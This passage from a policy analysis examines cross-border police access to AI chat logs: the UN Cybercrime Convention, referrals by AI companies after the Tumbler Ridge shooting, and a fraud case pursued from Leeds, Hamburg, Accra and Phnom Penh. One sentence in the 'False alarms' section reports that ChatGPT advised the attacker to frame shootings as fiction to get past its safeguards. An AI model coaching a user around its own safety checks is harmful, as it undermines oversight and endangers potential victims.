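The EU and 71 states signed the convention in Hanoi. In July 2026 the United Nations treaty database listed 79 signatories and three parties. Another 14 states, including India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway, signed that September, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). By 4 December there were 96 signatories (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). They included Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of the EU's member states, but not the United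 States.

Signing does not bind a state to the treaty's duties. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it, and it takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. GI-TOC, a research group that studies organised crime, thought after the Hanoi ceremony that reaching 40 should not take long, which looks too optimistic a year later. Russia itself had not ratified by August 2026, when Meduza reported that the government would send the treaty to parliament, with reservations, by the end of the year.

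### How it would apply to chat logs

The final text of the convention, which appears in the European Commission's *Annex 3 to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires each state to give its police certain powers. It would bind an AI company only through the laws each state passes.

These powers closely follow the Budapest Convention. They cover preservation (Article 25), production orders (Article 27), and searches and seizures (Article 28). The production orders are of the same two kinds as in the Budapest Convention, and only one kind can be used to obtain chats. States must make these powers available for any crime, however minor, if there is electronic evidence of it.

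Vietnam, for example, would have to give its authorities the power to order OpenAI to identify a Vietnamese ChatGPT user. But, like Belgium with Yahoo, it could not count on the United States to enforce the order.

#### A request from Surabaya to Dublin

The treaty would make more difference to requests between governments. Suppose Indonesia and Ireland, which have both signed, ratify it, and a detective in Surabaya is investigating a romance scammer. The scammer lives in Portugal, so his ChatGPT account is with OpenAI's Irish company.

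She would start with the treaty's own 24-hour contact network. The Indonesian contact would ask the Irish one to have the chats preserved, stating the crime, a brief summary of the facts and why the request is urgent. As in the Budapest Convention, the preservation would last at least 60 days and be extended once a formal request arrived.

The formal request would go from Indonesia's central authority to Ireland's. If the two countries had no mutual legal assistance treaty with each other, Article 40 of the UN convention would supply the procedure. The Irish authorities would apply Irish law, and OpenAI would receive an Irish order. The convention requires states to act "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline, so the detective might wait as long as she would for a response from the United States.

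The duty to help covers the crimes defined in the treaty and any other "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A romance scam qualifies regardless of the sentence, because Article 13 covers anyone who dishonestly uses a computer system to deceive a person into losing property. The Budapest Convention's fraud article, by contrast, probably requires interference with data or a computer.

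Extortion isn't one of the crimes the treaty lists. Article 16 covers sharing intimate images without consent, but not a scammer who has only threatened to share them. Extortion would still usually qualify as a "serious crime" under the treaty because of the prison sentence it carries.

#### American and Chinese companies

The United States would have no duties under the treaty unless it joined. If the scammer lived in Cambodia, his account would be with OpenAI's American company, so the treaty would not help the Indonesian detective. Even if the United States joined, she would still need an American warrant for the chats, because under Article 40 the requested state follows its own law.

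The UN convention could fill a gap in treaty coverage for users in Europe. According to EU Monitor, 26 of the EU's 27 member states were parties to the Budapest Convention in July 2025. The exception was Ireland, where OpenAI and Google have their European companies.

China has signed the treaty. If it ratifies, police elsewhere could use the treaty to ask Beijing for a scammer's DeepSeek chats. China could still refuse on grounds such as its sovereignty or security.

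### Compared with the Budapest Convention

| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Council of Europe members and states they invite | Any state |
| Crimes for which police must have powers to get stored data | Any with electronic evidence | Any with electronic evidence |
| Crimes for which states must help each other get stored data | Any with electronic evidence | The treaty's own crimes, and others that carry at least four years |
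| Fraud by deceiving a person online | Doubtful | Yes |
| Access to data abroad with a user's consent | Yes | No equivalent |
| Safeguards on police powers | National law, human rights duties and proportionality | The same, with a reference to an effective remedy |
| Refusal in political cases | Allowed for political offences | Allowed if the request is meant to punish someone for their opinions, religion, ethnic origin or similar |

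On paper, the UN treaty is in some ways more cautious than the Budapest Convention. It requires states to help with a narrower range of crimes, and Article 6 says that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. The main difference is which states can use it, since the signatories include Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, none of which belongs to the Budapest Convention.

One of the EU's reasons for joining is that the treaty would allow cooperation with the 112 UN members that were outside the Budapest Convention in 2025, according to EU Reporter's *Commission signs UN Convention to step up the fight against cybercrime* (2025). Many of those countries have fraud victims of their own or host the people who commit the fraud.

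### The objections

#### Dissent as a serious crime

The four-year test is based on the length of the sentence, and governments that punish dissent often impose long sentences for it. Insulting the monarchy carries three to 15 years in prison in Thailand, and "propaganda" against the state carries at least five in Vietnam, so both would count as serious crimes. OHCHR (2023), the UN human rights office, warned during the negotiations that many countries already had broad cybercrime laws and used them unjustifiably against people exercising their rights.

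The negotiators could have added a second test, such as death or serious injury, but that would also have excluded most extortion and many of the other crimes for which police want chats. They took the four-year figure from the UN's 2000 convention on organised crime. That convention has caused less alarm because it normally also requires an organised group and a link to more than one country. The cybercrime treaty drops both conditions, so police could request data about one person over a satirical poem.

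Dual criminality would often stop that request. Article 40 lets a state refuse help if the conduct isn't a crime under its own law, and insulting the Thai king isn't a crime in Ireland. The state may still choose to help, however. The protection also doesn't apply when both countries have the same repressive law. Cambodia, which has also signed, punishes insults to its own king with up to five years in prison.

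Preservation is easier to obtain. A state can refuse a preservation request for lack of dual criminality only if it has reserved the right to do so, and only for crimes that the treaty doesn't define. Ireland might therefore have to preserve the poet's chats while it waited for a disclosure request that it would almost certainly reject.

#### Safeguards that depend on national law

Article 24 requires each state to protect human rights and respect proportionality when it uses these powers. It requires review by a judge or another independent body only "as appropriate" and in accordance with national law. The Budapest Convention has the same weakness, though its members have more often been subject to a human rights court.

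CIVICUS Lens' *The global reach of the UN Convention against Cybercrime* calls the text the "bare minimum" that Budapest members needed to join, but welcomes its article on intimate images. The UN human rights office did not oppose a treaty in principle either. Its July 2024 *Submission of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* acknowledged that one could reduce impunity.

EFF, an American digital rights group, objects that the treaty has no way to suspend a state that systematically violates human rights. By contrast, the Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol will let a party stop sending personal data to another party that seriously breaches the protocol's data protection rules. Under the UN treaty, a government could still refuse another government's requests one by one.

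Article 63 of the convention lets one state take another to arbitration, and then to the International Court of Justice, over a dispute about the treaty. States can opt out, and Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have. If Vietnam misused evidence from another country, that country could complain but could not use Article 63 to take Vietnam to the court.

#### Secret requests

EFF also argues that the treaty would make political targeting hard to detect or challenge. The treaty requires states to have the power to make a company keep a preservation order secret. A government can also ask for its whole request to remain confidential. No article requires anyone to tell the user afterwards, and a user who doesn't know that police have read his chats can make little use of his right to an effective remedy.

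The Budapest Convention allows such secrecy too, but the new treaty could have required notice once the danger to the investigation had passed.

#### Technology companies

Industry bodies joined the opposition. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an association of technology companies, and the International Chamber of Commerce signed an open letter with rights groups that urged governments to consider withholding support (ARTICLE 19's *UN*). The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, feared that governments would use the treaty to harass company employees and weaken the security of company systems (Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on the UNCC ahead of the Signing Ceremony*).

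The fear about employees rests largely on Article 28, which requires states to let police order anyone who understands a computer system to provide the information needed to search it. An engineer visiting family in such a state could receive an order. However, the power covers only what is "reasonable" and only systems in that state's territory, so it should not extend to a server in California. The Budapest Convention has a similar rule. Brazil arrested a Facebook vice-president in 2016 without relying on either treaty.

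### What supporters say

At the signing ceremony, UN Secretary-General António Guterres promised that no country would be "left defenceless" against cybercrime, whatever its level of development (Mishra, 2025, *Sixty-Five Nations Sign First UN Treaty To Fight Cybercrime*). That promise matters most to countries with many fraud victims and few treaties. Indonesian police, for example, now have to rely on older conventions, letters rogatory or a company's goodwill.

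Supporters can also point to the convention's grounds for refusal. A state may reject a request that would harm its security or other essential interests, or that its own law would not allow in a similar domestic case. It need not send personal data if doing so would break its data protection law (Article 36), and it has no duty to help if it has "substantial grounds for believing" that the request was made to punish someone for their political opinions (Article 40).

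Articles 6 and 40 of the convention let governments protect people but don't ensure that they will. Article 40 only allows a state to refuse to help with political persecution. Article 6 requires a state to respect its human rights obligations, which may amount to a ban on helping, but those obligations vary by country.

Staying out of the treaty would not stop Russia from sending requests. It can already use older treaties or ask without one, and friendly governments can already exchange evidence. The treaty adds a general duty to answer, including between countries that have had little contact. Officials in those countries will often know the least about which of each other's prosecutions are political.

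### A fraud charge against an exile

In 2014 Russian investigators accused Vladimir Ashurkov, an ally of Alexei Navalny, of fraud. They claimed he had helped steal donations to Navalny's 2013 campaign for mayor of Moscow. Ashurkov had left for Britain, which granted him asylum in 2015.

A Russian exile in Vilnius who uses ChatGPT to write articles and keep track of donors could face the same accusation today. OpenAI's Irish company would hold the chats. If Russia and Ireland had both ratified the UN treaty, Russia could ask Ireland for them.

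The four-year threshold would not block the request, because deceiving donors online falls under the treaty's own fraud offence. Dual criminality would not block it either, because stealing donations is a crime in Ireland and the test in Article 35 depends on the alleged conduct, whatever each country calls it. The protection that works for the Thai poet fails here because the alleged conduct is a real crime.

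Ireland would then have to judge whether the accusation was a pretext. This would be easy if the accused were a known ally of Navalny, because Irish officials could find the asylum decision and years of press coverage. They would have strong reason to refuse the request, and European human rights law would probably require them to.

A provincial journalist who had angered a governor would be in more danger. Russia might say in its request only that she had taken money from advertisers under false pretences. Article 40 requires a summary of the facts but no supporting evidence, though Irish law might require some. Lithuania might know why she fled, but nobody is required to ask the authorities there. She could explain the case if she knew about the request, but Russia could ask for the request to be kept secret.

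OpenAI's human rights check on foreign orders would not help her, because the company would receive an Irish order that might not mention Russia.

If the chats reached Moscow, they could reveal the journalist's sources as well as her finances. Article 40 forbids Russia from using the chats for another investigation without Ireland's consent, but Ireland would struggle to find out whether Russia's security services had read them. Russia could also opt out of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes, as the first three parties did.

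The critics are therefore right that the treaty's text leaves room for abuse, even in a country with independent courts. Ireland could prevent it, as the supporters argue, but only if Irish officials examine the facts behind the charge. The treaty allows them to ask Lithuania about the suspect, demand evidence and insist on telling her later, but it doesn't require any of these steps.

### The proposed protocol

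Russia got its second chance because the resolution that adopted the treaty also directed the negotiating committee to draft a protocol covering additional crimes, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*. The committee meets from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the title of a document on the Austrian Parliament's page *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026).

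*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) compares the most ambitious proposals, which came from China and Russia. China's covers terrorism, extortion, online gambling, prohibited goods and intellectual property. It would also criminalize intentionally spreading false information using AI. Adding extortion would do little for police in most countries, because the crime usually carries at least four years in prison already.

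The offence of spreading AI-generated falsehoods would affect chat logs much more. Police would want the prompt to show that the user asked for something false, and the account details to identify the user. A government that treats criticism as false information could then seek a journalist's chats as evidence of the crime itself. If the protocol made this one of the treaty's own offences, the four-year threshold would probably no longer matter.

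China also suggests liability for companies that provide advertising, payment or technical support services and "should have known" that criminals were using them. This could go further than the existing treaty, which requires states to punish people who intentionally take part in the crimes it covers and to hold companies liable for taking part. If a court treated a chatbot as technical support, an AI company might feel obliged to watch its users more closely and report more of them.

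Russia's list is longer and includes extremism, public disorder, inducing suicide, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI. A catch-all clause would let states punish other intentional unlawful acts that people commit through computer systems and that cause substantial harm. Russia also wants more surveillance and online undercover work. In November, foreign ministry official Grigory Lukyantsev presented the protocol as a way to protect young people from recruitment and other dangers online, according to *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. He also wants it to cover the "rehabilitation of Nazism", which under existing Russian law can include false statements about the Soviet Union's role in the Second World War.

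#### The reservations

The United States calls the talks premature because nobody has yet tested the convention. The EU wants evidence of gaps first, and it wants any new crimes to be narrow and specific to computers. Norway opposes new offences where technology doesn't materially change the crime, or where another treaty already covers it. Britain would ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international rules leave a real gap. New Zealand says new technology alone does not justify new treaty duties.

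These objections apply well to the AI proposals. A scammer who uses ChatGPT to deceive a pensioner already commits fraud under Article 13, and a separate offence of criminal AI use would mostly add uncertainty. Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador broadly support a protocol but want limits on its scope. Brazil has raised technology-facilitated violence against women and children, where the existing text covers only some forms of abuse.

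The Global Network Initiative wants the opposite, to use the protocol to strengthen the treaty's safeguards. In its submission to the European Commission (*GNI Submission to the European Union’s call for evidence*), it asks governments to settle first how outside groups can take part in the Conference of the States Parties, the body that will oversee the treaty. Talks on this failed in January 2026. One proposal would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, so a group with evidence that a government had used a fraud charge to get a journalist's chats might not be allowed to name that government.

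According to GI-TOC, discussion of protocols would have to wait until states agreed on the conference's rules. Even if the committee starts drafting in January, the convention bars the conference from considering a protocol for adoption until 60 states have joined the convention. A protocol would then need consensus or, if that failed, a two-thirds vote, and it would bind only states that chose to join it.

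## 2026: companies that report users to foreign police unasked

Police can request data only about a crime they already know of. An AI company may see signs of a crime first, and it can then report the user to police on its own initiative. Such a report is called a referral. Referrals became a political issue after 10 February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling police.

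### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the account, and about a dozen employees read the chats, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some of them wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to The Next Web (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning", which was then its test for referring a user to police.

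The attacker got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. CIPPIC, an internet law clinic at the University of Ottawa, refers to "various accounts".

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*). OpenAI offered information about the banned account and later told police about the second one. It still had the banned account's chats more than seven months after the ban. Fraud investigators would benefit if OpenAI normally kept chats that long, but this case is weak evidence that it does, because the preservation order in the New York Times case was in force when OpenAI banned the account.

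#### A lower threshold

OpenAI had relaxed its criteria some months before the attack, after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral. O'Leary said OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found the account today. She did not say whether staff had reviewed earlier bans when they changed the criteria. Such a review might have brought the account to their attention again before February.

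Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and afterwards called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. The ministers asked for a direct link between the company and Canadian police, and O'Leary agreed to set one up. She also promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return, and would regularly review the threshold at which its automated systems flag an account. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police.

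OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the current procedure. Trained staff assess each flagged conversation in context, and a small number of cases go on to a fuller investigation. The company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It does not report most bans, including bans for violence, to police.

#### The dispute over the logs

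In the Californian negligence lawsuits over the shooting, OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act (SCA), British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing RCMP investigation as reasons to keep the attacker's chats sealed. Judge Corley rejected the last two arguments, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province wanted the chats released.

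The judge let the parties withhold advice on explosives and other weapons. She refused to redact possible sexual content, because the lawsuits are partly about how ChatGPT answered a user who said she was a minor. Police in another country who need a suspect's chats to stay confidential would do better to ask the court themselves than to rely on the AI company to argue for it.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

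OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo points out that it gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders cannot tell how much referrals have grown since the shooting. Referrals seem far more common than emergency requests from police. OpenAI received only 28 of those requests in the first half of the year. If both rates held steady, it made at least 14 referrals for every emergency request.

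OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt "violent plots". It linked to reports of two cases, one in Florida and one in Brazil.

#### The arrest in Brazil

In the Brazilian case, a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo told ChatGPT over about two months that he had offered someone money to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and asked where his urge to kill people came from. Diniz (2026) reported in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, for BBC News Brasil, that OpenAI told the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities. The justice ministry's cybercrime laboratory passed the case to the state police on 16 June. They arrested the man three days later, one day before they believed he would act. Correio Braziliense (2026) also reported that OpenAI had given the records to the FBI.

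Police found a knotted rope and four bottles of substances they could not immediately identify in his house. They also examined his phone to see whether he had really approached a hired killer. After 54 days they had not finished and prosecutors had not charged him, so a court released him on 13 August. He must wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother.

The man denies that he planned to hurt the boy. His lawyer argues that talking to a chatbot is not in itself a crime, according to Küstür (2026), in *ChatGPT mesajları sonrası OpenAI FBI’ı devreye soktu*. The lawyer also objects that OpenAI supplied the man's prompts but not ChatGPT's answers. Those answers could show whether he was following the chatbot's lead or ignoring its attempts to calm him. The referral may have saved the boy's life, but no court has found that the man planned to hurt him.

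#### Why the warning went through the FBI

OpenAI had a legal reason to go to the FBI first, because the SCA's emergency exception, if it applies to ChatGPT, covers only disclosures to American agencies. Going through the FBI is also practical because it has contacts in foreign governments, while an OpenAI employee in San Francisco is unlikely to know whom to call about a farm in Espírito Santo or how to check that the person who answers is a police officer.

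The direct link that OpenAI promised Canada is harder to reconcile with the SCA. Under the Act, the company may send the RCMP a user's name and login records, but the definition of content is broad enough to include a summary of what the user wrote. A name without an explanation would give officers little to act on. OpenAI could send the name to Canada and the chats to the FBI at the same time, though O'Leary did not say whether it planned to.

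### Reports of child sexual exploitation

American law requires a provider that learns of an apparent case of child sexual exploitation to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) through the CyberTipline. NCMEC reviews the report and forwards it to the appropriate police force, which may be abroad. According to OpenAI, a report can contain details of the user and the child, along with the illegal material itself.

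A report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the main way an AI company can alert police to the sexual extortion of a minor. Suppose a man in Manila poses as a girl online, persuades a 15-year-old boy in Leeds to send a nude photograph and threatens to show it to the boy's family unless he pays. The man uploads the photograph and the boy's messages to ChatGPT and asks for a reply. If OpenAI notices, it must report him to NCMEC, which can alert police in the Philippines and Britain. A detective in Manila might then receive the photograph and the messages without asking for them.

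She would still need mutual legal assistance for the rest of the account, but the report would help her show probable cause. She would also have more time, because American law has required providers since 2024 to keep the contents of a CyberTipline report for a year, longer than the ten months a treaty request is usually said to take.

#### 126,597 reports and 794 requests

OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency page. That is 159 times the 794 government requests for user data it received in the same period. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent about 80 times as many reports as in a similar period of 2024, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025).

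The comparison exaggerates the number of people involved. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image, and it also counts later additions to a report. A single government request can cover several accounts. Even so, an AI company is now far more likely to start a child protection inquiry than to answer a request from an inquiry already under way.

Perhaps few of these reports concern extortion. OpenAI gives no breakdown, but Anthropic does. Of its 15,079 reports in the same six months, 12,614 (84%) came from hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. The boy's photograph would be new, so hash matching would miss it. A classifier, a program trained to recognise such images, might catch it. Classifiers accounted for 2,018 of the reports. If the man had pasted in only text, the case would probably fall into the category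 that covers grooming, enticement, trafficking and imminent risk to a minor, which had 193 reports.

The duty to report applies only to the kinds of service that the SCA covers, a legal weakness that has attracted little attention. If a court held that the SCA didn't cover ChatGPT, the ruling would also cast doubt on OpenAI's duty to report. OpenAI would very likely keep reporting, but a less careful company could stop.

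### Fraud and extortion of adults

If the boy in Leeds had been 19, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the extortionist, and it might have had no lawful way to volunteer the chats. In most such cases the victim loses money and is often humiliated, which is not an emergency under the SCA. OpenAI's own test is risk of harm to others, and its April statement deals with violence and does not mention fraud.

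Some fraud cases involve physical danger, such as when an extortion victim threatens suicide or a scam worker is held captive. If a chat revealed either, the company could refer the case to the FBI, and police might then discover the fraud. But the company couldn't refer a case with no sign of physical danger, such as that of a pensioner calmly sending her savings to a scammer with a fake identity.

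OpenAI has more freedom to share account records than chats. Without being asked, it could send the police in Surabaya the name of a "Klub Romantis" account holder and preserve the chats, leaving the police to seek a warrant for them through the US government. It has not announced that it does this in fraud cases.

#### Bans, threat reports and sharing

Companies mostly respond to fraud by closing accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, though it doesn't say how many belonged to scammers. A ban interrupts a scam and costs the company little, but it doesn't recover the victim's money, and the scammer can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

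OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports, such as the one on "Date Bait". The reports warn the public and show police what kinds of records the companies may hold. They generally describe an operation without naming the people behind it, so a detective who recognises her case would still have to work out which account to ask about.

A company can also warn other companies. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it shares findings with partners where appropriate. For "Klub Romantis", a warning to the social network that carried the advertisements could have protected more people than a referral to police, and sooner. If the SCA covers ChatGPT, though, OpenAI needs a legal basis for disclosing what scammers typed, even in summary. It could rely on the exception that lets a provider protect its own rights and property, since scammers break its terms of use, but that argument is weaker if the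 disclosure's main purpose is to protect the public.

*Anthropic signale une menace à Claude, une femme arrêtée* (Nacer, 2026) describes how sheriff's deputies arrested a woman in Florida after Anthropic reported her conversation with Claude. According to the article, Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with police to prevent serious harm. A privacy policy cannot authorise a disclosure that the SCA forbids, so if the Act covers Claude, the clause is most useful in cases of physical danger, even though losing one's life savings might well count as serious harm in the ordinary sense.

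### Should companies report more?

Tumbler Ridge is the best argument for reporting more. Some of the employees who read the chats thought there was an imminent risk, but Canadian police could not judge for themselves or ask for the chats, because they did not know the chats existed. A Florida case also shows that an early warning can help. According to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, OpenAI reported a man who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

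The argument for reporting fraud unasked is that the company may see the whole operation while each police force sees only one victim. The "Date Bait" scammers used ChatGPT to list their targets. A referral could have helped police reach men who had not yet paid the final fee.

#### False alarms

In April 2026 an elite French police unit arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI had alerted France through Pharos, the French portal for reporting illegal online content, according to Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg*. It is unclear how the FBI learned of the chat, but OpenAI most likely reported it. Police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a psychiatric history, and doctors kept him in hospital against his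 will after his release from custody.

The alert may still have got a sick man into treatment, so not everyone would call it a mistake. But cases like his could become common. If one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users wrote something equally alarming, OpenAI would have about 1,200 people to assess every week. Reviewers also have to tell real plans from fiction. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker to describe shootings as fictional or hypothetical to get around its safeguards. If that case makes reviewers more suspicious of fiction, they will report more people who are only writing stories.

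Anthropic's figures on bans give some idea of how often companies misjudge users. It reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about one in ten. Users who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the error rate across all bans is probably much lower. A company can quickly reverse a ban, but it can't release a user from custody, where the farmer in Brazil spent 54 days.

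The chatbot can also be wrong. *La police US reproche à Anthropic des données fausses de l'IA Claude* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that American police had criticised Anthropic over false information from Claude about an unsolved murder. Foreign police who receive a referral through two or three agencies may struggle to tell which statements came from the user and which from the chatbot, particularly if they get only part of the conversation.

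#### Chilled speech and abusive police

The woman in Florida said she used AI as a diary. People who use a chatbot this way may stop confiding in it if they think staff will read their chats and call the police. Some would lose a harmless outlet, and others, like the farmer who asked where his urge to kill came from, might stop asking for help. In a separate privacy dispute, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

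Adding fraud to the reasons for a referral would expose many more users to being reported. Victims paste scam messages into ChatGPT to ask whether the messages are genuine, and bank staff and journalists study the same scripts. An automated system could flag all of them. A company could reduce this risk by reporting only networks that its investigators had already examined and banned, which would also give police a stronger case to start from.

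Referrals could be most dangerous in countries where police torture suspects or jail critics. A man who tells ChatGPT that he wants to kill the president may get a visit from a doctor in one country and disappear in another. OpenAI promises to check foreign orders for data against human rights norms, but in its April statement it set no similar test for referrals and did not say which foreign police forces may receive them. When a warning goes through the FBI, the bureau can withhold it or leave out the user's name. A direct link to foreign police removes that check. This is a small loss in Canada, which has independent courts, but other governments can now ask OpenAI for the same arrangement.

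## The end of 2026: one fraud case pursued from four countries, and the states with the least capacity

Most fraud never leads to a referral, so police have to request the data themselves. Their chances of getting it depend heavily on their country, as the invented case below illustrates.

A retired teacher loses $40,000 over four months to a man who calls himself Daniel and says he works on an oil rig. He accidentally sends her a screenshot of a ChatGPT window, which shows a draft of his next message and the account's email address, the same one he uses to write to her. Daniel lives in Dubai, so OpenAI's American company holds his account, though the police don't yet know where he lives. Suppose the teacher reports him in Leeds, Hamburg, Accra or Phnom Penh.

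All four police forces can start by asking OpenAI, through its portal, to preserve the account for up to 180 days. None of them can use the emergency procedure, because the teacher's money has already gone. For an emergency request, OpenAI requires police to explain how the data would avert the danger and why they have no time to get legal process.

### Four officers and a suspect in Dubai

The officer in Leeds has the best chance of getting the chats quickly, because Britain has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. She asks a Crown Court judge for an overseas production order, which the Home Office checks and sends to OpenAI. English law normally gives a company seven days from service to produce the data, so she might have the chats within a few weeks of applying.

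OpenAI could still ask for more detail, as Deedman and Propp report some American companies have done with British requests. The officer may never have seen an overseas production order, since Britain made little use of them in the agreement's first two years. She can't use one if Daniel turns out to be American, so she would be wise to get the account's name and login records before asking for the chats.

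In Hamburg, getting Daniel's name may be the easiest step. German law in principle allows the authorities to contact American companies directly, and they often do. The best figures come from SIRIUS, a project in which Europol, the EU's police agency, and Eurojust, its agency for prosecutors, help investigators get data from online companies. Their *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) counts 303,289 requests from EU authorities to eight companies in 2024. Germany sent 140,179 of them (46%) and got data in 79% of cases. OpenAI was not one of the eight companies, so its rate could be quite different.

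The chats are harder to get. A German judge can order them under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation because fraud carries up to five years in prison in Germany, and OpenAI would normally have ten days to comply. But the company could object that it offered its service to Daniel in Dubai, not in the EU, or that American law forbids disclosure. A court might take months to settle either point. A careful prosecutor would therefore send a treaty request to the United States at the same time and expect a result in about ten months.

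The Regulation could even make it harder for German police to get a name. In late 2025 Europol and Eurojust asked companies whether they would keep answering voluntary requests once the Regulation applied. Some were undecided, some planned to keep answering them alongside the new system, and others planned to stop disclosing data voluntarily. If OpenAI stopped and argued that the Regulation didn't cover a user in Dubai, the officer in Hamburg would need American help just to identify that user.

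Ghana has no mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, but both countries belong to the Budapest Convention. The officer in Accra first gets a High Court order for subscriber information and sends it to OpenAI, which may give her the name and login records or refuse. To get the chats, she takes her evidence to Ghana's central authority, which sends a request to Washington under the Convention. An American judge must then find probable cause. The screenshot should be enough, because it links the account to the email address and the fraud.

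She should allow at least ten months. Unlike Cambodia, Ghana can use the Convention's 24-hour network to have the chats preserved until the American authorities decide on her request. Ghana also signed the Second Additional Protocol in June 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *Hungary, Cabo Verde and Ghana bring number of signatories* (2023), and the UN cybercrime convention in October 2025. The government planned to put the UN convention before parliament in 2026, according to Class FM's *Sam George represents President Mahama at UN cybercrime convention signing in Vietnam*, but Ghana had not ratified it by December. Ratifying either treaty would not yet help with Daniel's account, because the United States has ratified neither.

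The officer in Phnom Penh has the weakest position. Cambodia is outside the Budapest Convention and has no mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States. If he can show that Daniel belongs to an organised group, his government can make the request under the UN's convention on organised crime. Otherwise, a Cambodian court has to send letters rogatory through diplomats. Either way, someone must translate the file from Khmer, and OpenAI's commitment to preserve the chats may expire before the request reaches a judge. He can ask OpenAI directly for the name if he has an order that would bind a Cambodian company, but OpenAI might refuse on human rights grounds.

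In April 2026, Cambodia's Senate passed a cybercrime law that should give agencies more power to investigate online fraud (Minh Khanh, 2026, *Cambodia adopts cybercrime law, tightening control over online fraud activities*). The law may help police in Phnom Penh to search a scam compound, but it gives them no power over a company in California. Cambodia could also ask to join the Budapest Convention. According to the Council of Europe's guidance for new members, it would need a law, or at least a draft, that puts the Convention's rules into effect, and the existing parties would have to agree to invite it.

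| | Leeds | Hamburg | Accra | Phnom Penh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and login records | British order or direct request | Direct request or EU order | Direct request with a High Court order | Direct request with a binding Cambodian order |
| Route to the chats | CLOUD Act agreement | EU order or treaty request | Budapest Convention request | Organised crime convention or letters rogatory |
| Judge who must approve access to the chats | British | German for an EU order, American for a treaty request | American | American |
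| Likely time for the chats | A few weeks | Ten days if OpenAI accepts the EU order, otherwise months | Ten months or more | Probably longer than for Ghana |
| Main risk | The suspect turns out to be American | OpenAI objects to the EU order | Washington gives the case low priority | The chats disappear before the request arrives |

The times are estimates, partly because OpenAI does not publish how long it takes to answer.

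### If Daniel lives somewhere else

If Daniel lived in Spain, his account would be with OpenAI's Irish company, and the officer in Hamburg would probably get the chats first. Nobody could argue that OpenAI had offered him its service outside the EU. The company would have to produce the chats within ten days unless Ireland objected or the company still claimed that American law applied. Britain's agreement with the United States might not help with data that an Irish company controls, so the officer in Leeds would probably have to ask Ireland for legal assistance. The officers in Accra and Phnom Penh would have to do the same. If Ireland is still outside the Budapest Convention, Ghana may have no better basis for its request than Cambodia.

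If Daniel lived in Texas, neither the CLOUD Act agreement nor an EU order would be much use, so all four officers would need an American warrant. But the FBI could open its own investigation and get a warrant without waiting for a foreign request. Sending the evidence to the FBI might therefore be the quickest option, especially if he had American victims too.

The Cambodian officer would gain most if Daniel lived in Phnom Penh. He could search Daniel's flat under Cambodian law and might find the chats on a phone, without asking OpenAI for anything. The officers in the other three countries would need Cambodia's help to do that. But the Cambodian officer would need the equipment and training to copy the phone's contents in a way that a court would accept.

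### What police forces lack

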